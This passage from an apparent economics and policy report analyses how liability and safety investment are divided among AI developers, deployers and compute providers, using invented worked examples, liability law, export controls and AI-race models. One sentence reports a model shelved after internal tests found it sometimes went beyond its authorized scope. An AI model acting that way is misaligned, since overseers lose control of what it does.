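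New liability encourages safety work by making each accident more expensive. But it also makes the AI product less profitable, which reduces sales and therefore how much firms would save by having fewer accidents. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the new cost firms can avoid by making the product safer.

Suppose that the deployers in the earlier example aim for a safety level of 10, and that their profit margin before accident costs is half the highest price customers would pay. New liability then raises the avoidable cost of accidents by 20%. If it also adds an unavoidable cost, the target rises to 10.4 when that cost reduces the margin by 10%, but falls to 9.8 when it reduces the margin by 20%. A rule that charged firms for injuries they could not have prevented might therefore reduce safety.

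The result for split liability requires the contract to set the deployer's safety investment as well as the fee. In this version of the model, Tsoy has the firms bargain over both together, because a liable developer wants the deployer to invest at least a minimum amount in safety. Suppose instead that the contract can't specify this investment, and that the law moves 40% of accident losses to the developer. The deployer then saves only 60% as much by preventing accidents. In the earlier example with ten deployers, the safety level falls from 10 to about 7.7, even though total liability hasn't changed.

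The firms must also be able to pay. A small deployer that would go bankrupt after a serious accident has little reason to guard against losses beyond its assets. Moving some of its liability to a large developer then changes who pays and gives the developer a reason to check how the deployer uses its model. Finally, the firms need the same information about the risk. A developer that can't distinguish careful deployers from careless ones may charge them all the same fee, so the careful ones pay for accidents that others cause.

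### Who had the last chance to prevent the accident

Strict liability makes a firm pay whether or not it was careless, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. When one party acts before the other, the law must also decide how much care to expect from someone who discovers an earlier mistake. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in the 1983 article *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*.

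English and American courts developed the *last clear chance* doctrine for such cases. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), the owner of a donkey had left it on a road with its front feet tied, and a wagon ran it over. At the time, victims who had been careless themselves usually could not recover damages. The owner still won, because the driver could have avoided the donkey by driving with proper care. Without this exception, drivers would have had less reason to slow down for animals carelessly left in the road.

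Courts could face a similar choice when they divide a patient's damages between a developer and a deployer. In this invented example, the developer can pay 4 to train its model thoroughly. The deployer sees whether the developer has done this, then decides whether to pay 6 for a full review.

| Developer trains | Deployer reviews | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 20 | 20 |
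| Yes | No | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The right level of care for the deployer depends on what the developer has already done. Total cost is lowest when the developer trains and the deployer skips the full review. But if the developer fails to train, the deployer should review, because this reduces the total from 20 to 8.

If the law makes a developer that skipped training pay for all the harm, the developer would owe 20, so it has a strong reason to train. However, if it skips training by mistake, the deployer has no reason to spend 6 on preventing harm that the developer will pay for.

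Under a last-clear-chance rule, the deployer must pay if it could have prevented the harm but did nothing, so it reviews whenever the developer has failed to train. If the developer skips training, it then owes only the remaining harm of 2, which is less than the 4 that training would have cost. The total cost rises from 7 to 8, and the deployer pays most of it. The first mover is again free riding, this time because of a court's decision instead of a safety floor.

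The law can correct both incentives by making a careless developer reimburse the deployer for the review as well. Skipping training would then cost the developer 8, so it would prefer to train. If it skips training anyway, the deployer still has a reason to review, because it must pay for the harm if it doesn't.

Most common-law courts now divide damages by each party's fault, an approach that has largely replaced the last-clear-chance doctrine. The timing problem remains, because these courts still have to decide how much care a deployer owed after it saw the developer's mistake.

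### When one failure causes the next

Sometimes a failure early in the chain makes every later firm fail too. If a developer's service goes down, the notes assistant stops working, and the clinics that rely on it fall behind. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024), in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, study how firms should share the resulting losses.

Making the firm that failed first pay for all the losses can lead firms to invest too much in prevention, even though the rule seems fair. If the largest losses occur at the end of the chain, every earlier firm spends heavily to avoid paying for them. Gudmundsson and colleagues show that the waste has no upper limit, and that the firms can spend more on prevention than the losses they are trying to prevent.

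The efficient rules leave some of the loss with later firms, because those firms might have failed anyway. Suppose a developer's failure costs its deployer 10 and the deployer's clinics 90. A deployer that invests efficiently would have failed one time in five even if the developer's service had worked, so the developer's failure adds 82 to the expected losses (10 plus 80% of 90). Under an efficient rule, the developer pays 82 and the deployer pays the remaining 18. If only the deployer fails, it pays the full 90.

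All the firms in this model invest at the same time, so it doesn't show who should go first. But their investments are complements, because a deployer's backup system is worth more when the developer's service is likely to keep running. A developer that visibly committed to a reliable service could therefore encourage deployers to invest too. The model fits outages better than errors in notes, since a reviewer can catch a wrong dose before it causes further harm.

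Sharing losses also depends on every firm being able to pay. Gudmundsson and colleagues mention Takata, whose defective airbags led to one of the car industry's largest recalls. Takata filed for bankruptcy, and carmakers had to cover some of the cost.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product causes death, injury or certain other harm to individuals. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud.

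The directive also covers components. If a defective AI model makes a notes assistant defective, an injured patient may be able to claim from both the assistant's manufacturer and the model's developer. When both are liable for the same harm, the patient can recover the full amount from either. This protects the patient if a small deployer goes bankrupt, and it gives the developer a reason to care about its customers' finances. But the developer has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the deployer's product or from the deployer's instructions.

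A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. Fine-tuning might count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or makes the product riskier. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to provide updates the product needs to stay safe. A developer therefore has to continue its safety work after it releases a model.

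Firms can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive, but they can largely decide between themselves who ultimately pays. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to reclaim damages from a small company that supplied defective software. Tsoy's result suggests that such agreements needn't weaken safety if the price reflects them and the contract also specifies each firm's safety work. Tsoy's two opposing effects apply where the directive adds new liability by making a developer liable for harm that nobody previously had to pay for.

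### What indemnities cover

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each offered business customers an indemnity against certain copyright claims over the output of their AI products. Microsoft's indemnity applied only if customers used the content filters and other safeguards built into its products.

These promises show that developers will take on some of their customers' legal risks. A developer can assess the copyright risk of its training data before it sells the model, but the risk to patients also depends on how the deployer adapts the model and how carefully clinicians review its notes. A developer would therefore probably charge more to cover injuries to patients than copyright claims, or attach stricter conditions.

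Microsoft's condition suggests how an indemnity for injuries could work. A developer could promise to cover a patient's claim only if the deployer had tested the assistant after fine-tuning and required clinicians to approve every note. The deployer would then have a reason to take these precautions even though the developer would pay for accidents. If the developer published these terms before deployers built their products, and could not easily withdraw them, it would also be moving first, and deployers could plan around the terms.

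## Where compute providers fit in the order

Like a developer offering an indemnity, a compute provider can attach conditions to what it sells. It knows less about the finished product than the developer does, but it can act before and during a model's training, and after the model is in use.

### What a provider can do and see

The table summarises the levers that Heim and colleagues describe and their 2024 assessment of what providers can observe.

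| When | What the provider can do | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Check identity, set security standards and contract terms | Who the customer is and what hardware it wants | Whether the customer will do what it says |
| During training | Look for large or suspicious workloads and ask about them | Probably the type of workload and the amount of computation | The training data and the safety tests |
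| After release | Limit or cut off service | Who is using the machines, and how much | Which model is running and how it behaves |

Before training begins, a provider could refuse to supply a very large amount of computing power until the developer proves it has given the government any notice the law requires. The provider could also add safety conditions to its terms of service, so that it can act without waiting for a regulator.

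During training, the provider can rely mainly on billing and usage data it already collects. It can probably use these records to distinguish training a large model from running one for users. But a developer could split its work among several providers so that none sees the whole job, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard way.

After a model's release, a provider can easily shut down a customer's account because it controls the machines. Blocking a single model is harder, since the provider would need to look at the customer's code or data to identify it. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", which uses protected areas of a chip, may eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

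A compute provider may know that a developer has trained an enormous model without knowing whether the safety training was any good. The provider can most easily enforce conditions about identity, security or the amount of computing power.

### Identity checks in US law

A proposal by the Commerce Department (2024) would require American cloud firms to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The law firm Baker Botts says cloud firms would also have to report to the government when foreign customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then block those customers or set conditions on their use of the cloud, according to WSGR, another law firm.

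The consultation on this proposal closed on 29 April 2024, the latest date in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a summary by the tracker AGORA, uses a March 2025 copy of the proposal and describes it as not yet enacted.

A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, wants to stop companies from renting chips abroad that the controls prevent them from buying. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. TechCrunch estimates that the threshold equals the computing power of about 750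 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule's purpose is national security, and it doesn't require anyone to make an AI product safer, but it creates duties before and after a sale. Before shipping chips, a supplier must ask about the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve this warning sign before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives a stricter reading, in which the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

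A data centre that starts using its chips for a restricted purpose after the sale needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres already providing such services must get a licence within 90 days to continue. Firms may also have to find out who their customers' customers are, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give them this information.

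Firms may doubt that the rule will last. WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for all of it, since the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau that authority. The House passed the act 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it had not become law when the rule came out.

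Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud firms report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, firms may rarely report valuable customers, whose business they would risk losing.

Chip suppliers also set their own conditions. Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their graphics chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud firms to verify where its chips are.

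A chip seller has most of its influence before the sale. If a buyer later breaks a promise, the seller can refuse the next order but usually can't switch off the chips it has already delivered. A cloud firm keeps control of its machines, so it can set conditions before giving a customer access and cut off that access if the customer breaks them.

### Three firms investing in turn

The two-firm model of substitutes, in which each firm's safety work replaced some of the other's, extends to three firms. Suppose the compute provider invests x, the developer y and the deployer z, and safety S is the sum of the three. As before, each firm gains S − S²/2 and pays half the square of its own investment. These figures are again invented for illustration.

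If the firms choose simultaneously, each invests until the cost of a little more equals the gain, 1 − S. Each therefore invests 0.25.

If they choose in turn, the deployer goes last and invests (1 − x − y)/2. It cuts its investment by half a unit for every unit that the developer adds, so the developer counts only half of the usual gain and sets

y = (1 − S)/2, which gives y = (1 − x)/5.

An extra unit from the compute provider leads the developer to cut 0.2 units and the deployer to cut 0.4. Safety rises by only 0.4, so the provider sets

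x = 0.4(1 − S), which gives x = 4/29, or 0.138.

| Order | Compute provider | Developer | Deployer | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Provider, then developer, then deployer | 0.138 | 0.172 | 0.345 | 0.655 |
| Best joint choice | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.900 |

The earlier a firm moves, the less it spends. In the two-firm model, the first mover earned slightly more than it would have if both firms chose at the same time. Here the compute provider moves first but earns slightly less than it would under simultaneous choice, 0.431 instead of 0.438, because the developer also spends less and leaves more of the work to the deployer.

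This model is limited as a guide because the three firms' work isn't interchangeable. For example, a nurse who reviews notes can't stop a thief from copying the AI model.

### Security that protects everyone's work

Heim and colleagues describe the security work of compute providers and AI companies as complementary. The provider typically protects the buildings, hardware and network, while the AI company trains its staff and controls who can use its account.

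A compute provider's security can also make safety work by the developer and deployer more worthwhile. Suppose a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. With strong security, all of the developer's and deployer's safety work keeps its value, but with basic security only half does. Safety is then

S = g(y + z),

where g is 1 with strong security and 0.5 with basic security. Each of the three firms gains S, and the developer and deployer each pay half the square of their own investment. Strong security costs the provider 1.2 and basic security costs nothing. The units are not comparable with those in the previous table.

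The developer and deployer each do best by investing g, which is 1 with strong security and 0.5 with basic security. The resulting safety is 2 with strong security and 0.5 with basic. A provider that commits first, where the others can see it, therefore gains 1.5 by choosing strong security, which is more than it costs.

If the other firms can't see the provider's choice, it won't affect how much they invest. Strong security would then benefit the provider by at most 1, less than its cost, so the provider chooses basic security. The others expect this and invest 0.5 each. Unlike in the substitutes model, a visible early commitment by the compute provider makes the product much safer in this model.

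The commitment must set a high enough standard to matter. Heim and colleagues judged that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer could together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

### When a threat to suspend is credible

A compute provider could also threaten to cut off any of a developer's models that turn out to be unsafe. The developer will believe the threat only if the provider would be better off carrying it out when the time comes. For a provider that cares only about money, this means the profit it loses by suspending service must be smaller than the liability it expects to avoid.

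Suppose a provider expects to earn $20 million in profit over the rest of a developer's contract. It learns that the model is faulty and has a 10% chance of causing an accident for which the provider would owe $100 million. Suspending service would avoid an expected loss of $10 million but give up $20 million in profit, so the provider keeps the model running. The developer can predict this and ignore a threat to suspend service. If the provider would owe $300 million, the expected loss would be $30 million and the threat would be credible.

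High demand for computing power also makes the threat of suspension more credible. If the provider could rent the same machines to someone else for a profit of $15 million, suspension would cost it only $5 million, and the threat would be credible even with the smaller liability. Milder threats are more credible too. Heim and colleagues mention stopping a single workload, reducing a customer's computing power or charging a fine, any of which may let the provider keep the customer.

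Poor information weakens the threat. If the provider thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the model is faulty, and a sound model would cause no accidents, its expected liability falls from $10 million to about $3.3 million. It would then keep the model running even if suspension cost only $5 million.

The provider's liability may also be much smaller than the harm to patients. A law could make the threat of suspension credible by fining providers that keep serving a developer after a regulator tells them to stop. But suspension can also cause harm, for example if clinics suddenly lose a notes assistant they depend on. It may not remove the danger either, since the developer might move the model to another provider.

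Even a credible threat could lead a developer that moved first to leave more of the safety work to the deployer, if the provider promised to cut off products based only on the safety of the finished product. The safety floor in Laufer and colleagues' model has the same effect. The provider could avoid this by setting separate conditions for each firm, but it would need to know what each firm had done.

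### Subsidising the computing power for fine-tuning

Computing power also affects how much deployers adapt a model. Qian and colleagues model a developer that runs its own computers and charges two competing deployers for fine-tuning and for using the finished models. The developer sets both prices before the deployers decide how much data to use.

Each product's quality is α + V, where α is the quality of the original model and V is the amount of fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning costs the developer c_F·V² in computing power, and preparing the data costs the deployer c_V·V². The computing cost rises faster than the amount of data because larger jobs need more chips, which spend more time exchanging information.

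Qian and colleagues ask which policies would increase consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they pay.

| Policy | When it increases consumer surplus | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for computing power | Only when computing and data costs are relatively low | The developer and deployers can all gain |
| More price competition between deployers | Only when computing or data costs are relatively high | The developer and deployers can all gain |
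| More quality competition between deployers | Always | The developer gains and the deployers lose |

As chips become cheaper, subsidies may therefore start to benefit customers, while policies that promote price competition may stop doing so. Qian and colleagues report that Beijing's city government has already committed 100 million yuan a year to subsidize computing power for firms that offer services based on large AI models.

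These results are about consumer surplus, not safety. The model assumes that more fine-tuning always improves a product, but fine-tuning has made some medical models less safe. A subsidy could therefore increase consumer surplus while making products more dangerous, especially if customers don't notice the danger or other people suffer the harm.

The model has no separate compute provider either, because the developer owns the computers. Laufer and colleagues' model and Tsoy's model also leave out the compute provider's safety decisions. So none of the three models tests how safety investments by a compute provider, a developer and a deployer affect one another, or which party should invest first.

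### When one company owns the cloud and the model

When one company is both the compute provider and the developer, all that matters about the order is whether that company or an independent deployer commits to safety first.

In the three-firm substitutes model, suppose one company owns the first two firms and counts the gains of both. If it chooses at the same time as the deployer, it invests 0.333 in each role and the deployer invests 0.167. Safety is 0.833, compared with 0.750 when all three firms are separate. If the company commits before the deployer, it invests 0.25 in each role and so does the deployer. Safety is then 0.750, compared with 0.655 when three separate firms invest in turn. Joint ownership raises safety in both cases because the company takes into account how its investment in each role benefits the other.

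The company can also give its cloud staff access to the developer's code and data, which removes much of the problem of hidden effort between them. But the cloud business is no longer an independent check on the developer. If it suspends a model, the company loses the profit from selling the model as well as from hosting it. Suspension may still be worthwhile because the company also bears the developer's liability, but managers may be reluctant to report their own company's failures. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight should cover a company's use of its own computers, so that it can't avoid the rules by calling that use internal.

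Close partnerships can create similar conflicts without full ownership. Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples. A provider that depends on one developer for much of its revenue has more to lose by suspending it. Suspension is also less of a threat to a developer that uses two providers and can quickly move its work between them.

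## Releasing or adopting before others

A hospital that buys a notes assistant has to decide when to switch it on, and the company that sells it has to decide when to build on a developer's newest model. The timing can change how much harm a product does even if safety spending stays the same. A firm that waits can learn from other firms' mistakes, but it may lose customers to those that went ahead.

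### Waiting for someone else to find the faults

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two deployers could each build a notes assistant on the same new model, which has a 0.6 probability of being safe for this use. A deployer that uses the model gains 1 if it is safe and loses 1 if it isn't. Waiting one period reduces any later payoff by 10%. If either deployer uses the model, both learn before the next period whether it is safe.

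Going ahead now is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. A deployer that waits while the other goes ahead will use the model only if it proves safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. If both wait, neither learns anything and each goes ahead a period later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18.

| | Second deployer goes now | Second deployer waits |
|---|---|---|
| First deployer goes now | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.54 |
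| First deployer waits | 0.54 and 0.20 | 0.18 and 0.18 |

Each deployer would like the other to go first. It is an equilibrium for one to go and the other to wait, but two identical firms have no obvious way to settle who does which. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each goes ahead at once with a probability p that makes going and waiting equally attractive:

0.2 = 0.54p + 0.18(1 − p), so p = 0.056.

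Both therefore wait 89% of the time. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.2, the same as if the firms couldn't learn from each other. If they could agree that one would go first, they would earn 0.74 together instead of 0.40, and the follower could pay the leader 0.17 so that each ended up with 0.37. A developer could arrange something similar by charging the first deployers less and later ones more.

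Adding deployers makes it less likely that anyone goes first. With ten deployers, each goes ahead at once with a probability of only 0.6%, and the chance that anyone does falls from about 11% to about 6%.

Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, found this pattern in a more general setting. Investors in their model earn higher returns when more of them have an opportunity to invest, but they don't know how many do. Each can learn by watching how many others invest. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, delay cancels out all the gains from this learning. Once there are many investors, adding more only increases the number who delay. A quiet period ends in either a surge of investment or a collapse.

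These investors see only what others decide. A deployer can often also see how a rival's product performs, which probably gives it an even stronger reason to wait.

### Learning in the lab or from use

The two deployers learned about the model only if one of them used it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, regardless of how many firms have adopted it. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, because some industries may not be able to return to the old technology after a disaster.

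In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce that chance to about 8%. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

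In this model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because the harm from misuse grows with the technology's capabilities and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but generally isn't enough. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which would let industries with little potential for harm adopt freely and make the others wait.

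*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning from use. In the paper's two-period model, the probability of discovering a harmful product in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted it.

The next table applies Gans's model to the notes assistant. In each period, the product now earns 1 if it is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful, with the second period discounted by 10%. If there is a lab, it detects a harmful product 80% of the time. The last two columns give the share of clinics that should adopt in the first period to benefit society most.

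| How society learns | Chance of harm | If clinics can withdraw the product | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| From use | 40% | All | 78% |
| From use | 60% | All | None |
| In the lab | 40% | All | None |
| In the lab | 60% | None | None |

The figure of 78% comes from maximising Gans's payoff formula directly, because the solution printed in the January 2024 manuscript doesn't match that formula.

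Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay corresponds to the lab rows with irreversible adoption. The contrast between learning from a lab and learning from use is greatest when the product has a 60% chance of being harmful but clinics can withdraw it. If only use can reveal the harm, trying the product brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.36 in the second, since clinics will keep it only if it proves safe. If a lab can detect the harm, there is no reason to accept the first-period loss.

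A notes assistant probably involves both kinds of learning. A supplier can check for wrong doses by running the assistant on recorded consultations. It is much harder to test in advance whether doctors will stop reading the notes carefully after six months of good drafts. Gans argues more generally that lab learning can identify an AI system's direct effects but not what happens once people adapt to it.

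Deployers may thus adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the harm, or too late because nobody pays them for what others learn from their experience.

### When being early pays

Suppose the first deployer to launch wins customers that a later one can't win back. If this leaves a follower with a third of its original gain, waiting while the other launches is worth 0.18 instead of 0.54. Launching now is worth 0.2, so both deployers launch immediately. In this example, they do so whenever a follower would keep less than 37% of the gain. Mason and Weeds (2003) similarly conclude that, for irreversible investments in general, an advantage to being first can reduce or eliminate the value of waiting.

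A firm also has less reason to wait if a rival's failure would hurt it anyway. One badly flawed notes assistant might lead clinics to abandon all such products. Suppose both deployers lose 1 if the product is unsafe, whether one or both of them launched it, and that a follower again keeps its full gain. Waiting while the other launches is now worth 0.54 − 0.4, or 0.14, so a deployer that expects its rival to launch will launch too.

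This can happen even when launching has a negative expected payoff. If the product has a 0.4 probability of being safe, launching it is worth −0.2, but waiting while the rival launches is worth −0.24 (0.36 − 0.6). Both firms would be better off if neither launched, yet each will launch if it expects the other to.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a similar trap in their model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which some firms keep racing despite a negative expected value. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a game of pre-emption to study the related question of why the United States and China are speeding up investment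 in AI under the kind of uncertainty that normally favours delay.

Racing isn't inevitable, though. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

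In equilibrium, the firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. When they hold back, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits, while a firm that is behind races to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and holding back are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time.

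### Compute limits, mergers and public projects

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With only a few, extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase it. A limit on computing power, which compute providers could help enforce, might therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two or three firms more dangerous.

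Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Mergers could reduce the number, although customers might then lose the benefits of competition. The researchers also see merit in a publicly funded AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. It could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more cautious.

They also find that a single firm can help by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, which should lead its rivals to slow down as well. But in Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), rivals slow down only partly when one developer restrains itself, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone.

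Gan's main scenario follows three developers from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the rule that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an outside scenario, then set the strength of competition so that developers would choose to race at that speed.

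Under the same formulas, the effect of a compute limit depends on its design. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that developers use half of it to improve their models' capabilities. If a limit halved the computing power available at every date but let it keep doubling, developers who still used half of it this way would finish in about 22 months instead of 18. If the limit stopped computing power from growing, they would need about 32 months.

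In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the jointly best pace. Real releases are delayed and leave out some research, so they would have a weaker effect.

### How people behaved in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a new technology. In every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

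A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

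The findings about competition come from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that when the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 83% in one version of the analysis and 90% in another.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safely, each step a participant was ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice in one version of the analysis, and 21% lower odds in the other, where the result was not statistically significant. After the participant had chosen unsafely and the opponent safely, the estimates instead suggest that participants who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafely again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations don't establish cause and effect.

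The players were also direct rivals rather than firms at different points in a supply chain. The experiment may offer some evidence about competing developers or competing deployers, but it doesn't show how a deployer reacts when its supplier skimps on safety.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model to a few users first and expand access if nothing goes wrong, rather than releasing it to everyone at once or holding it back. The four-month pilots that NHS England allows for notes assistants apply this idea to a single product.

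In the original example, where the model has a 0.6 probability of being safe, releasing it immediately to every deployer is worth an average of 0.2 per deployer. Suppose instead that 10% of deployers start now and the rest wait one period. If this pilot is certain to reveal whether the model is safe, the average value rises to 0.51. If it has only a 50% chance of revealing a fault, the value is 0.34, and if it has a 10% chance, 0.21. A small pilot is therefore worth much more if the developer looks hard for faults at sites where they are likely to show up, such as clinics with complex cases.

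In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should control this kind of expansion when firms learn both from use and from the passage of time. The regulator may know less than the firm and can't be sure how much of the harm to others the firm will ignore. No one can scale the technology back down.

The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is for the regulator to cap how widely the firm can use the technology at each date and adjust the cap as new evidence arrives. The firm may stay below the cap if it learns something worrying. Under some technical conditions, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

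OpenAI limited one release and shelved another in September 2026. It began offering its GPT-6 Astra model to selected organisations on 3 September, with wider access to follow within days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had classified these as "Critical", the level that requires the most caution under its own safety framework.

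This made little difference to a company that wanted to use Astra for clinical notes. But a company that sells security testing, unless it was among the testers, could only build on the version that refuses advanced cyber requests, use another developer's model or wait. It would learn something by waiting only if OpenAI or the testers shared what they found.

In the other case, deployers got no early access. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests in which the model sometimes went beyond its authorized scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Deployers could keep their existing models or switch to a rival's, but none could volunteer to adopt the new model first. In Gans's terms, OpenAI had learned about this fault in the lab. Any faults that only widespread use would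 reveal remained unknown to both OpenAI and potential deployers.

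## When later parties cannot see earlier effort

A deployer can test a newly released model, but the results show only roughly how much safety work the developer did. Most of the earlier examples assumed that the deployer knew this exactly. If the deployer knows nothing about that work, the two firms are in effect choosing simultaneously. Between these extremes, the deployer may rely on a test that is sometimes wrong, or may have to pay to find out.

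### What hiding effort does to the earlier examples

The table uses the substitutes and complements models again and adds a middle case, in which the developer knows there is a 50% chance that the deployer will see its investment. Like the other worked examples in this section, it is an illustration and not a result from the literature. Each pair gives the developer's investment first and the deployer's second.

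| Chance that the deployer sees | Substitutes | Safety with substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 and 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.273 and 0.364 | 0.636 | 0.379 and 0.345 |
| Certain | 0.200 and 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.429 and 0.357 |

When investments are substitutes, hiding the developer's effort makes the product safer, because the developer can no longer get the deployer to do more by doing less itself. The deployer's profit rises from 0.34 to 0.389, and the developer's falls from 0.40 to 0.389. When investments are complements, hiding the effort lowers both investments and both profits, because the developer can't encourage the deployer to invest more by going first. With separable returns, the order made no difference, so hiding the effort makes no difference either. In the weakest-link model, the firms can again get stuck at any equal pair of investments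 from 0 to 0.5.

Hidden effort also keeps the floor of 0.49 from backfiring in the example from Laufer and colleagues' model. Each firm invests 0.25, as under simultaneous choice, and safety stays at 0.50.

The deployer earns 0.1875 when it cannot see earlier effort and 0.0049 when it can, so it would pay a good deal to be unable to look. Partial secrecy may be enough to keep the developer from cutting its investment to zero. If an unlawful product earns nothing, the developer gains from that cut only if it thinks the chance that the deployer will notice is above 77%.

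### A test that is sometimes wrong

In the table, the deployer either sees the developer's investment or knows that it hasn't seen it. If the deployer instead relies on a test that is occasionally wrong, it can't tell a surprising result from an error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise of this kind can eliminate the first mover's advantage.

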